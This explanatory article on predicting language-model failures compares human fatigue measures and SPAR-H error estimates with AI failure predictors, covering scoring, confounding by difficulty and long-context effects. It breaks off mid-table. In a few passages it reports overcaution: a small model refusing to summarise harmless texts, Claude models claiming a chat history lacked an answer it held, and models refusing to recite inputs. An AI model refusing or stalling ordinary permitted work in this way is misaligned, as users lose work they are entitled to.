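# Warning conditions that predict when a language model will fail

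## Human fatigue and what an equivalent for language models would have to do

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Language models answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and some of their output is wrong. A *failure* is an output that misses a criterion set in advance, such as a wrong answer, a fabricated fact, a violated instruction or an endless loop. A *warning condition* is something observable before or during a run that is associated with a higher chance of failure. Examples might include a very long input or an unfamiliar kind of question. People look for these conditions because checking every output by hand takes too much work, and a failure discovered afterwards may already have done harm.

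Safety engineers have worked for decades on predicting when people will make mistakes, and fatigue is their best-known case. Fatigue is a reduced capacity for mental or physical work that follows from lost sleep, long hours awake, the time of day or a heavy workload. A supervisor who knows when a pilot woke up and when the shift began can use those times to estimate the risk before the pilot makes a mistake. The US Air Force turned this into software in 2000 and 2001. A planner enters hours of work and sleep, the program draws a curve of predicted performance, and the planner moves the duty periods until the curve stays above 90%. Fatigue also increases errors in many kinds of work, and sleep removes it.

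### What sleep researchers have measured

Researchers usually measure fatigue with the psychomotor vigilance test, which is deliberately dull. A person watches an empty box on a screen for ten minutes and presses a button whenever a counter appears in it, at random intervals of two to ten seconds. A response that takes half a second or longer counts as a lapse. Basner and Dinges (2011), in *Maximizing Sensitivity of the Psychomotor Vigilance Test (PVT) to Sleep Loss*, gave the test every two hours to 31 adults who stayed awake for 33 hours, and to 43 others who spent only four hours in bed on each of five nights. They calculated the effect size as the average change within a person divided by the standard deviation of those changes. For lapses and response speed, it was 1.59 to 1.94 after the night without sleep, which is very large for a psychological measurement, and 0.88 to 1.21 after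 the short nights. Mean and median response times, which many earlier studies had reported, showed a much weaker effect in the same people.

Williamson, Feyer and colleagues compared the effects of fatigue with those of alcohol because a legal blood alcohol limit means more to a transport regulator than an effect size. In *Development of measures of fatigue* (2000), they kept 39 people, about half of them long-haul truck drivers, awake for 28 hours and tested them on eight tasks. On another day they gave the same people measured doses of alcohol and repeated the tasks. After 17 to 19 hours awake, performance on most of the tests had fallen as far as it did at a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, a common legal limit for driving. Many people are awake for 17 hours on an ordinary day. *Machine Learning Models for the Classification of Sleep Deprivation Induced Performance Impairment* found a similar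 pattern in an experiment over 25 hours awake, with lapses rising slightly after 13 hours and more sharply after 17.

Sleep loss harms some abilities more than others. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables* (Lim and Dinges, 2010) pooled 70 articles on people who had gone without sleep for up to 48 hours. The losses, in standard deviations, were as follows.

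| Kind of task | Measure | Average loss | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple attention | Lapses | 0.76 | Yes |
| Working memory | Accuracy | 0.56 | Yes |
| Complex attention | Accuracy | 0.48 | Yes |
| Short-term memory | Recall | 0.38 | Yes |
| Processing speed | Accuracy | 0.25 | No |
| Reasoning | Accuracy | 0.13 | No |

Lim and Dinges warn that they had few studies of reasoning, so they may have missed a small real loss. Still, their result is consistent with the Williamson experiment, in which sleep loss had no effect on a logical reasoning test but alcohol made people markedly less accurate on it. This matters when applying the idea of fatigue to language models, which mostly do reasoning and writing, because those are not the abilities that fatigue impairs most in people.

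Lim and Dinges also asked why some studies found bigger losses than others. Of the variables they tested, only the number of hours awake predicted the size of the loss in accuracy, and none predicted the loss in speed. Hours awake are therefore informative, but much of the variation has other sources. One is individual vulnerability, and Basner and Dinges stress that people differ widely in how much the same night of lost sleep affects them.

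Fatigue affects performance separately from task difficulty. *Effects of Partial and Acute Total Sleep Deprivation on Performance* used memory tasks at several levels of load. Harder versions reliably produced worse results. Sleep loss also worsened performance, but the size of this effect did not depend on load, so tired people did worse even on the easy version.

People are poor judges of their own fatigue, at least after drinking coffee. Lowrie and Brownlow (2020), in *The impact of sleep deprivation and alcohol on driving*, tested 30 volunteers in a driving simulator and found that a night without sleep impaired them more than alcohol near the Scottish legal limit. After coffee, the sleepless drivers felt better but drove worse.

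The evidence about short breaks is weaker than the evidence about sleep. A 2003 study of an industrial workforce found that the risk of injury more than doubled over two hours of continuous work and fell almost to its starting level after a break, even one of ten minutes. Tucker, Lombardi and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact of Rest Breaks on Temporal Trends in Injury Risk*, tried to replicate this with 4,645 injuries from a large engineering company and 407 hand injuries from a range of workplaces. Risk rose from the first half-hour to the second and then mostly levelled off. They doubt that fatigue explains either pattern. They also noticed that reported injuries at one site fell steeply in the last half-hour of the shift, probably because workers did not want to spend their own time filling in forms about minor injuries. Failure records, including software logs, depend partly on whether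 people report the failures.

### From a condition to an error probability

Human reliability analysis estimates how often people will err at a given task, so that engineers can include human errors in the same risk calculations as equipment faults. Engineers need such an estimate to compare a tired operator with a worn valve, because knowing that tired people make more mistakes is not enough.

One widely used method is SPAR-H, which analysts apply to nuclear power plants. *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* (Gertman, Blackman and colleagues, 2005) is the official manual, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later issued a step-by-step guide. The analyst first decides whether the task is diagnosis (working out what is going on), action (doing something about it) or both. The base error probability is 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. The analyst then rates eight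 *performance shaping factors*, conditions that make error more or less likely: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, equipment interface design, fitness for duty, and work processes. Each rating has a multiplier, and the analyst multiplies the base probability by these to get the adjusted estimate. Two further steps account for errors that make later errors more likely and set a minimum for the result.

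The manual treats fatigue as part of fitness for duty. For example, an operator near the end of a long night shift may have to work out why a pump has stopped. This is a diagnosis task, so the base error probability is 0.01. The manual's table multiplies this by 2 for high stress and by another 2 for moderate complexity, which gives a rested operator an error probability of 0.04. The multiplier for "degraded fitness" is 5, which raises the tired operator's probability to 0.20.

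With three or more unfavourable factors the manual requires a correction, because plain multiplication can push a probability above 1. With N for the base probability and C for the product of the multipliers, the corrected probability is

P = (N × C) / (N × (C − 1) + 1)

Here that is 0.20 / 1.19, or about 0.17. The formula multiplies the *odds* of error (the chance of error divided by the chance of success) by C, whereas the simple version multiplies the probability by C. Odds can grow without limit while the probability stays below 1.

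Under these assumptions, handing the problem to a rested colleague cuts the estimated error probability from 17% to 4%, and a plant manager can weigh that reduction against the cost of calling someone in.

The multiplier of 5 for fatigue is best read as a reasonable convention that puts fatigue on a common scale with other hazards, rather than as an exact value. Boring and Blackman wrote *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (2007) because the manual did not clearly explain where its multipliers came from. They traced most of them to an older method from the era of analog control rooms. The manual also applies the same 5 to diagnosis and to action, which fits awkwardly with the sleep experiments, where attention suffered far more than reasoning. The conflict is only partial, because diagnosis in a control room includes noticing the alarm.

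Newer methods are more detailed. The NRC's IDHEAS breaks a task into detecting, understanding, deciding and acting. Its data set, described in *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023), covers 20 performance-influencing factors, including mental fatigue, and gives error probabilities for 555 combinations of conditions and actions. In *NuHF-Claw*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) criticize even these methods for running mostly offline, before or after the event. They propose a system for nuclear control rooms that updates the operator's estimated error probability during the work and requires human approval when the risk passes a threshold. A useful warning condition for a language model would also have to update the estimated risk during the work, since a single run may be over in seconds.

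### How a language model writes

Software first splits the text into *tokens*, which are often words or parts of words. A model's *context* is all the tokens available to it when it produces the next one. In a typical chat, the context consists of the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages, any documents or search results, and everything the model has written so far.

The tokens pass through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a *hidden state*, a long list of numbers that holds what the model has computed about that position so far. *Attention* moves information between positions. For each token, the model scores the tokens in its context, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and mixes information from those tokens into the current hidden state in proportion to the weights. Because the weights add up to 1, fifty pages of irrelevant text that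 each draw a little weight can leave less for the one sentence that matters. Only experiments can show whether this does harm in practice.

The model uses its final hidden state to compute the next-token distribution, which gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the context and starts again. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 rounds, and an early mistake stays in the context for all later rounds.

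*Entropy* measures how spread out the distribution is. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the possible tokens, then

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Suppose only four tokens are possible. If each has a probability of 0.25, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. High entropy sometimes reflects doubt, but entropy also rises at the start of a sentence that could begin equally well in a dozen ways. It can be very low while the model completes a popular misconception.

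All these quantities exist before the answer is complete, so they could in principle serve as warnings. Someone who runs the model on their own machines can record hidden states and attention weights, but a customer of a commercial service may get only the text.

### Where the analogy is weak

A night without sleep changes a person's brain, but a language model's *weights*, the billions of numbers set during training, stay the same throughout a conversation and for every user that day. (These are not the attention weights, which the model computes afresh for each token.) If a user leaves mid-conversation and returns the next morning, the model has neither tired nor recovered.

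Within a session, anything that resembles fatigue must come from the context, because the context is the only thing that changes apart from the randomness in picking tokens. A new session starts with a fresh context, though some products add notes from earlier conversations to it. Clearing the context therefore does immediately what sleep does overnight, but unlike sleep, it also discards whatever useful information had built up.

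Researchers can make exact copies of a language model's context, which they cannot do with a tired person. They can save the context at message 200, ask a hundred different questions, each in a separate copy, and ask the same questions in an empty context. This makes it easier to separate the effect of a long session from the effect of the hard tasks that tend to make sessions long.

The term "fatigue" may also imply too much, because human fatigue has a recognisable cause and cure, and a model's failures may not share either, even though one proposed measure for long runs is already called the Fatigue Index. An unfamiliar question looks more like a gap in training, which SPAR-H treats as a separate factor. SPAR-H's full list of eight factors, of which fatigue is only one, might be a better parallel.

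### Four requirements

A warning condition that did for language models what fatigue does for people would have to meet four requirements:

1. Someone can observe it before the failure.
2. It predicts failure beyond what the difficulty of the task already predicts.
3. It holds across tasks and across models.
4. Someone can act on it.

A warning condition must be observable before the failure. This rules out the total length of an answer, which is known only when the answer ends, and never known if the failure is an endless loop. The number of tokens written so far could serve as a warning condition, as could any property of the input, which is available before the model produces its first token.

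Task difficulty is the most likely source of false discoveries. Suppose 1,000 easy tasks fail 5% of the time and 1,000 hard ones fail 40% of the time, and length has no effect on either. If 900 of the easy tasks are short and 900 of the hard ones are long, short tasks fail 8.5% of the time and long tasks 36.5%. Length predicts failure here only because the hard tasks are mostly long. It could still help someone who has no other way to tell hard tasks from easy ones, but it would not be evidence of anything like fatigue. The memory experiments on sleep loss avoided this problem by varying load and sleep separately, and experiments on models can vary difficulty and the suspected warning condition separately too.

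Human fatigue would only partly meet the requirement of holding across tasks, because it affects reasoning so little. A warning condition for language models also has to hold across models, because developers replace them every few months. A threshold tuned on one model may be useless on its successor. The effect should at least keep the same direction on the new model, even if the numbers have to be measured again.

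The possible responses to a warning take fairly little effort: starting a new session with a short summary, trimming the input, running the task again, or passing it to another model or a person. The right response depends on the condition. Clearing the context may help if the context is too long, but it won't help if the model lacks the knowledge to answer the question. The response also has to be worth the time and compute it takes, given how often the warning occurs, just as a plant could not stay staffed if it sent operators home at every minor sign of fatigue.

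## Defining failure and scoring a predictor

Whether a warning condition meets these requirements depends on what it is supposed to predict, and one model can fail in several unrelated ways. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited the small language model that Apple lets developers use in their apps. The model made up answers to 69% of 110 questions that rested on a false premise, for example about something that does not exist. It also refused to summarise 18% of 310 harmless texts, yet its summaries stuck to the source more often than those of three models of similar size. A condition that predicts made-up answers may be useless for predicting refusals, and making the model more cautious to prevent made-up answers could well cause more refusals.

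### Unit, judge and timing

The unit of failure can be a single answer, one step of a longer task or the whole task. Long tasks are mostly done by *agents*, language models that use tools and work in many steps. If each step has a 1% chance of an error and any error ruins the task, a task of 50 steps fails about 40% of the time. Failed tasks are then much more common than failed steps, so the two need different predictors. Real agents also correct some of their mistakes, so a wrong step does not always lead to a failed task.

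Researchers also have to judge each output, and they often use ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris", one of the answer's six words matches. The score is 0.29 out of 1, so with a common cutoff of 0.3, this correct answer counts as a failure. Many researchers now ask a second language model whether the two answers mean the same thing.

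The reference answers may be wrong. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a customer-service benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks). Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks. An agent that solves a faulty task and reports high confidence looks overconfident because its answer is scored as wrong. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped the faulty tasks, almost all the agents looked more predictable.

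The last choice is when the signal becomes available. Some signals exist before the model writes anything. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict success before generation. It did better than predictors based on the question's wording or length. For one model, however, the correlation between the probe's predictions and actual success fell from 0.58 to 0.40 as the reasoning setting went from low to high, perhaps because more can happen after the probe reads the activations. Other signals, such as the entropy of each token, appear during generation. Signals computed from the finished answer can still stop someone from acting on it, but they come too late to save the time and compute used to produce it.

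### Four ways to score a predictor

Suppose a predictor gives every output a risk score between 0 and 1. Three outputs that failed have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four that succeeded have 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The usual measure of such a predictor is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random failure has a higher risk score than a random success. With m failures and n successes,

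AUROC = (pairs in which the failure scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (m × n)

Here the failure with a score of 0.9 ranks above all four successes, the one with 0.6 ranks above three, and the one with 0.3 ranks above two. The failure ranks higher in 9 of the 12 failure-success pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. The *Brier score* treats them as probabilities and takes the average squared error. If pᵢ is the predicted probability that output i fails, and yᵢ is 1 if it failed and 0 if it did not, then for N outputs

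Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A perfect predictor scores 0. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) compares predictions with observed frequencies. The researcher sorts the outputs into bins by predicted probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average prediction p_b and the share of outputs that failed f_b, and weights it by the number of outputs n_b in the bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |f_b − p_b|

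The *risk-coverage curve* shows what happens when someone accepts only outputs with a score up to a threshold t:

coverage(t) = accepted outputs / all outputs

risk(t) = failures among accepted outputs / accepted outputs

Accepting only the four lowest-scoring outputs in the example gives 57% coverage and 25% risk, compared with 43% risk for accepting every output.

A predictor can rank well and still give badly wrong probabilities. Dividing every score in the example by 10 leaves the order as it was but ruins the probabilities:

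| Measure | Original scores | Scores divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Risk at 57% coverage | 25% | 25% |
| Brier score | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| ECE (two bins, split at 0.5) | 0.03 | 0.38 |

After the division, the average predicted risk is below 5%, although 43% of the outputs failed. Predicting 43% every time would get a better Brier score, 0.24. The error in the probabilities does not matter to someone who only wants to know which outputs to check first, but it matters a great deal to someone who weighs the expected harm of a failure against the effort of a check. With enough labelled outputs, a developer can fix the probabilities by replacing each score with the failure rate observed at that score, though a bad ranking is much harder to fix.

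A predictor can also be well calibrated without separating successes from failures. Always predicting 43% gives perfect calibration here but an AUROC of 0.5. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents built on 15 models to rate their own confidence after each task. Newer models were noticeably better calibrated. On GAIA, a benchmark of web browsing and other assistant tasks, their ratings separated successes from failures no better than those of older models, and the ratings of some of the most recent models were worse at this.

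Brier scores are hard to compare across models because they depend on the base rate, the share of all outputs that fail. Always predicting the base rate gives a Brier score of 0.25 if half the outputs fail but under 0.05 if only 5% do. AUROC avoids this problem, although the share of alarms that are real still depends on the base rate. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) also note in *PredictaBoard* that a model that always fails is perfectly predictable, so they score each model together with its predictor. The score is the share of questions that users can keep while the error rate stays below 5%, 10% or 20%.

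### Detecting a failure and forecasting one

An alarm forecasts a failure only if it goes off before the failure begins. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) distinguishes detection from early warning for failures with a definite starting point. The detection rate is the share of failing responses that set off an alarm. The early-warning rate is the share of those responses in which the first alarm came before the failure began. If a model starts to repeat itself endlessly at token 800, an alarm at token 850 counts only as detection, while one at token 700 gives 100 tokens of warning.

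Early alarms can also happen by chance. An alarm that goes off at random on one token in 500 has about an 80% chance of going off before token 800. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* therefore compares each monitor with random alarms that flag tokens at the same overall rate.

Detecting an error in the context is also different from predicting whether it will lead to a wrong answer. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave five small models arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced one intermediate answer with a wrong one. A probe trained to distinguish the corrupted contexts from clean ones had an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every model. They then used the same probe to predict which corrupted problems a model would get wrong after getting the clean version right. The AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, no better than guessing. A probe trained on the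 final outcomes might have done better.

A forecast must also use only information available when it is made. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, rebuilt a published monitor that read the first 25% of each run. Its AUROC fell from 0.63 to 0.57 when it read a fixed number of turns instead. Finding the 25% point requires knowing the run's final length, which alone gave an AUROC of 0.61.

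### Confounding by difficulty

A harmless condition can look dangerous if it occurs more often in hard tasks. In the earlier example of 2,000 tasks, long tasks failed 36.5% of the time and short ones 8.5%, only because most of the long tasks were hard. Length alone would predict failure with an AUROC of 0.70 across all the tasks, but its AUROC would be 0.5 within the easy tasks or within the hard ones.

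Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues show the same effect with two real programming tasks. An agent tried each ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives each run its task's failure rate, without looking at the run, has an AUROC of 0.90 across the 20 runs. Within either task it is 0.5, because all ten runs get the same score. In general,

AUROC over all runs = w × AUROC within tasks + (1 − w) × AUROC across tasks

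where w is the share of failure-success pairs that come from the same model attempting the same task. In the two-task example w is 18%. In the large benchmarks that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined it was below 0.1%, so the overall AUROC reveals almost nothing about whether a predictor can tell a good run from a bad run of the same task.

The effect is large in practice. On 80,036 runs of coding agents, using the failure rate of the same model's other attempts at the same task to predict whether each run would fail gave an AUROC of 0.945. A predictor that read the first five turns of each run reached 0.69 overall but only 0.54 among runs of the same task.

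Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, found the same thing in models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Earlier probes that predict whether the reasoning will end in a correct answer had reached AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.95. Bulut took 192,315 published answers from DeepSeek-R1 and predicted whether each was correct using only the results of other attempts at the same problem. This gave an AUROC of 0.873, within the range of the probes. Bulut then rebuilt a probe that reads a model's activations after only four tokens. It reached 0.849 across problems but 0.496 between attempts at the same problem.

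Differences between models can inflate the AUROC too. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, pooled the results of many agents and assigned the same difficulty to every task. The AUROC was still 0.715, because some agents are better than others.

A predictor of difficulty is useful for choosing which tasks to attempt. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs with a budget of two million tokens. The replay solved 162 of 500 tasks when it favoured those that were easy for another model and needed few tokens, and 53 when it took the tasks in order. But a predictor of difficulty cannot show whether to interrupt a particular run, as an equivalent of fatigue would have to.

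Some information is specific to the particular run, and it grows as the run continues. On one set of coding runs that all lasted at least ten turns, the AUROC within tasks rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. Failures of weaker models were also easier to predict. Among 17 models, the AUROC within tasks was 0.83 for the weakest but 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. If this pattern holds, predictors that worked on older models may work less well on current ones.

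### Separating a warning from difficulty

**Matched tasks.** Running one model many times on the same task holds difficulty constant. However, only tasks with both successes and failures are informative, and these were 22% of the model-task combinations in the largest set of coding runs. Researchers can also group different questions of equal difficulty. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) did this on nine benchmarks with four models, and the models' stated confidence still separated right from wrong attempts with an AUROC of 0.74. Bulut's probe did far worse within problems, perhaps partly because it was applied only four tokens into an answer, when there was little to judge.

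**Controlled interventions.** A researcher can test whether a condition has an effect by changing it and leaving everything else alone. Matching cannot show this, because two runs of the same task may differ in more than the suspected condition. *U-Space* (2026) found that the median length of incorrect reasoning was 1.33 to 4.79 times that of correct reasoning on its four benchmarks. To test how length itself affects uncertainty estimates, the paper kept the question and answer fixed and lengthened the reasoning between them without adding information. Some estimates rose and others fell, depending on how they combined the values along the text.

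**Trivial baselines.** If each task has only one run, a researcher can't compare runs within a task but can still test whether a signal improves on predictions from the question alone. In Bulut's test on new problems, the question alone gave an AUROC of 0.83, and adding signals from the first 512 tokens raised it to 0.85. The uncertainty was too large to rule out either no benefit or a moderate one.

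Response length is another baseline that any proposed predictor should beat, and some do not. In one comparison by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, three simple measures of how far a run had progressed predicted failure better than a probe reading 2,048 internal values. Within tasks, neither predicted failure much better than chance.

How well output length predicts failure also depends on the kind of problem. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.93 across eight models on a set of competition mathematics problems. On other kinds of problem, the AUROC was 0.08 to 0.22 lower.

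### How response length distorts comparisons

Length can also bias the scoring if it affects both the predictor and the judge. A common measure of uncertainty is the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer has a total probability of 0.35 and a twenty-token answer 0.12, even though the individual tokens are equally likely. ROUGE-L also gives long answers lower scores, as in the Paris example. A correct but wordy answer therefore looks uncertain and is also counted as a failure, so the measure appears to have predicted a failure that never happened.

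Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out when a judge's mistakes matter. If they are unrelated to the uncertainty measure, they pull its AUROC towards 0.5. Let a be the share of outputs marked correct that really are correct, and b the share of outputs marked as failures that really are failures. Their result then simplifies to

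measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

If both shares are 90%, a true AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.74. All measures' scores shrink in the same proportion, so the best measure still ranks first. If the mistakes depend on something that also affects the measure, such as length, some scores rise while others fall, and the ranking can change.

Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty measures on four models and four sets of questions. They judged the correctness of the answers in seven ways, and the ranking of the measures changed with the judging method. Answer length alone was competitive when the method relied on word overlap, but came last when a language model was the judge. They also had four people check each of 450 answers, and the language-model judges agreed with these people best.

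*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) illustrates how large the distortion can be. On one set of questions, perplexity, a measure of how unlikely an answer is under the model that wrote it, predicted a Mistral model's failures with an AUROC of 0.85 when ROUGE-L scored the answers and 0.58 when a language model judged them. But for a Llama model, perplexity did slightly better on average with the language-model judge. In another test, repeating sentences in the answers without changing any facts raised the AUROC under ROUGE-L from 0.85 to 0.96.

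The two sets of experiments give different results on whether length is a good predictor under a better judge. In *The Illusion of Progress*, the average length of ten sampled answers reached an AUROC of about 0.72 for both models, not far behind the more complicated methods. Santilli and colleagues used the length of a single answer instead of an average, which may explain part of the difference. They also asked for one brief sentence, which leaves length less room to vary.

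Dividing by length does not solve the problem. Perplexity and average token entropy both adjust for the number of tokens, but Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, found that both still tended to fall as answers got longer. They fitted a straight line to uncertainty against length and kept only each answer's distance from the line:

corrected uncertainty = uncertainty − (α × length + β)

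Removing the length trend works for translation, where output length depends mainly on the source text and has little to do with quality. In mathematics, longer answers were wrong more often, so removing the whole trend would also remove a real warning. Vashurin and colleagues used a set of marked answers to estimate how accuracy changes with length, then put that part of the trend back.

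## Context length and what fills the context

Input length is the easiest warning condition to observe, because software only has to count tokens. Many models now accept a million tokens, or roughly 700,000 words. To separate length from difficulty, researchers take a task a model can already do, add irrelevant text, and check whether the model still succeeds.

The content of the added text may also hurt the model's performance, regardless of the text's length. Researchers disagree about the effect of length partly because they padded their tasks with different kinds of text.

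### Lost in the middle and context rot

*Lost in the Middle* (2023) found that models were worse at using information near the middle of a long input than information at the beginning or end. In the most common test of this ability, called needle in a haystack, a tester hides one sentence in a long document about something else and asks a question that the sentence answers. Newer models get nearly perfect scores, so many people have assumed that these models handle long inputs reliably.

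In *Context Rot* (2025), Hong, Troynikov and Huber objected that the test is too easy because the needle usually shares words with the question. They work for Chroma, which makes software for finding relevant text, so they have a commercial interest in the answer, though they published their code. They tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, at eight input lengths and eleven needle positions. The haystacks were research papers or essays by Paul Graham. For each haystack they wrote one question and eight needles, some worded much like the question and others only loosely related to it.

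Scores fell as the input got longer in every experiment, and they fell faster when the needle was less similar to the question. Adding distractors, which are sentences similar to the needle but wrong, lowered scores further. For example, one needle gave the best writing tip from a college classmate, and one distractor gave a tip from a college professor. One distractor lowered scores, four lowered them more, and the effect grew with input length. The needle's position made no notable difference, unlike in the 2023 work. All 18 models did better when the haystack's sentences were in random order, and Hong and colleagues have no explanation for this.

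Another test used 306 questions about long chat histories. Each model answered them once from the full history, about 113,000 tokens, and once from only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All the models did better on the short version. The gap was widest for the Claude models, which often replied that the history did not contain the answer. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, could not work out how many days separated a gardening workshop from the planting of some tomatoes, although both dates were in the history. Such a reply counts as a failure if failure means not giving the correct answer, but not if it means making up an answer.

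In another test, the models had to copy a long run of one repeated word with a single different word in it. Accuracy fell as the run got longer. At 5,000 words, Qwen3-8B fell into an endless loop, repeating a paragraph about needing a break and some fresh air. The input and output grew together in this test, so the length of either could have caused the failure.

### Padding problems that a model can already solve

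A model may fail on a long input because it does not find the relevant passage. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to rule out this explanation. They split each problem into the evidence, which held all the necessary facts, and the question. They put the evidence at the beginning of the input, the question at the end, and up to 30,000 tokens of padding in between. In the main experiment, the padding was Paul Graham's essays.

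The experiments used four tasks: adding three numbers from a list of 50, school mathematics (the GSM8K benchmark), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and writing short Python functions (HumanEval). The main models were Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two small models with public weights.

Separate runs tested whether a model could find the evidence by asking it to recite the evidence and the question, and only exact copies counted. Llama recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems exactly, both without padding and with 30,000 tokens of it. Yet the padding lowered its MMLU accuracy by 24.2 percentage points, from 63.2% to 39.0%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. Most of the loss, 21.4 points, appeared by 7,500 tokens, far below the model's official limit of 128,000.

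A model that can recite the evidence on request may still fail to use it when answering directly. The recitation check does not rule this out, because Du and colleagues did not measure retrieval in the runs they scored for accuracy.

The essays could also have distracted the model, so further tests used emptier padding. One test replaced the essays with blank spaces. Another put the spaces before the evidence, so that the evidence was right next to the question. A third *masked* the padding, so that the model's attention could not reach it. Masked tokens still count towards position, so the question came as far after the evidence as before. Llama lost the following number of percentage points with 30,000 tokens of each kind of padding.

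| Task | Accuracy without padding | Essays | Spaces | Masked padding | Spaces before the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 96% | 85 | 48 | 50 | 20 |
| GSM8K | 88% | 12 | 7 | 20 | 7 |
| MMLU | 63% | 24 | 20 | 21 | 19 |
| HumanEval | 57% | 48 | 32 | 50 | 18 |

On MMLU, the loss was 19 to 24 points regardless of the padding's content or position. On the sums, the loss fell from 85 points to 20 when the padding was blank and no longer separated the evidence from the question, so length alone explains only a small part of the 85-point loss. The individual figures are noisy because Du and colleagues ran each experiment once. For instance, with masked padding, Llama lost 70 points on the sums at 26,250 tokens but 50 at 30,000.

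These numbers also show how well length would work as a predictor when difficulty is held constant. For a condition that is either present or absent,

AUROC = ½ + ½ × (share of failures with the condition − share of successes with the condition)

If Llama attempted 1,000 MMLU questions without padding and the same 1,000 with 30,000 tokens of essays added, it would fail 368 times without padding and 610 times with it. Long inputs would make up 62% of the failures and 38% of the successes, so predicting failure from input length would give an AUROC of 0.62. The AUROC is modest despite the 24-point drop in accuracy because the model also often fails on short inputs. For the sums, which Llama almost always gets right without padding, the same calculation gives 0.93.

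### Uneven results for larger models

Du and colleagues also tested three commercial models with blank padding, and the results were much less consistent. GPT-4o got every sum right at every length and never lost more than 8.5 points on any task. On MMLU it lost 1 point at 30,000 tokens, so length would have predicted its errors on that test with an AUROC of 0.51. Gemini 2.0 did up to 8.6 points better on school mathematics with padding than without. Its score on the programming task fell by 11 points at 7,500 tokens but by only 1.8 at 30,000.

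Claude's accuracy on MMLU fell from 82.2% to 14.6%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model probably stopped answering with a single number, as the task required. That would still be a failure, but a different one from choosing the wrong option. The published table also has identical figures for Claude on the sums and the programming task, which looks like a copying error. Du and colleagues did not run the recitation check on the commercial models because some of them occasionally refused to recite long inputs.

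One remedy is to have the model copy out the relevant passages, then answer from a new prompt that contains only those passages and the question. On school mathematics problems padded with 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it scored without padding. GPT-4o gained at most about 4 points on two sets of questions with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. The method works only if the model copies the right passages.

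### Neutral filler and rival statements

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, argues that the content of the added text matters far more than its length, at least when the task is to find a fact. The argument starts from the way attention divides its weight. The share that goes to the evidence is

a* = exp(s*) / (exp(s*) + Σ exp(sⱼ))

where s* is the attention score of the evidence and the sⱼ are the scores of all the other tokens. Suppose the evidence has a score of 12 and each irrelevant token a score of 0. Since exp(12) is about 163,000 and exp(0) is 1, the evidence keeps 99% of the attention among 1,000 irrelevant tokens and 84% among 32,000. Adding one rival that also scores 12 cuts the share to 46%, and three rivals cut it to 24%.

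To test this, Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a context and asked for the river's code. Liu varied the filler but kept the sentence's position and the context length the same. Neutral filler was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. Competing filler was sentences in the same form as the hidden one, with other codes. Liu also masked the neutral filler, as Du and colleagues had done with theirs. The five models had public weights and 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

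The measure of damage was

loss = ln(p_short / p_filled)

where p_short is the probability that the model gives to the correct code without filler and p_filled is the probability with it. Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model that Liu tested most fully at long lengths, had these results.

| Filler | Median loss at 32,000 tokens | Probability of the correct code divided by | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.004 | 1.004 | 96% to 99% |
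| Neutral but masked | 1.20 | 3.3 | 48% to 54% |
| Competing | 4.76 | 117 | 11% to 21% |

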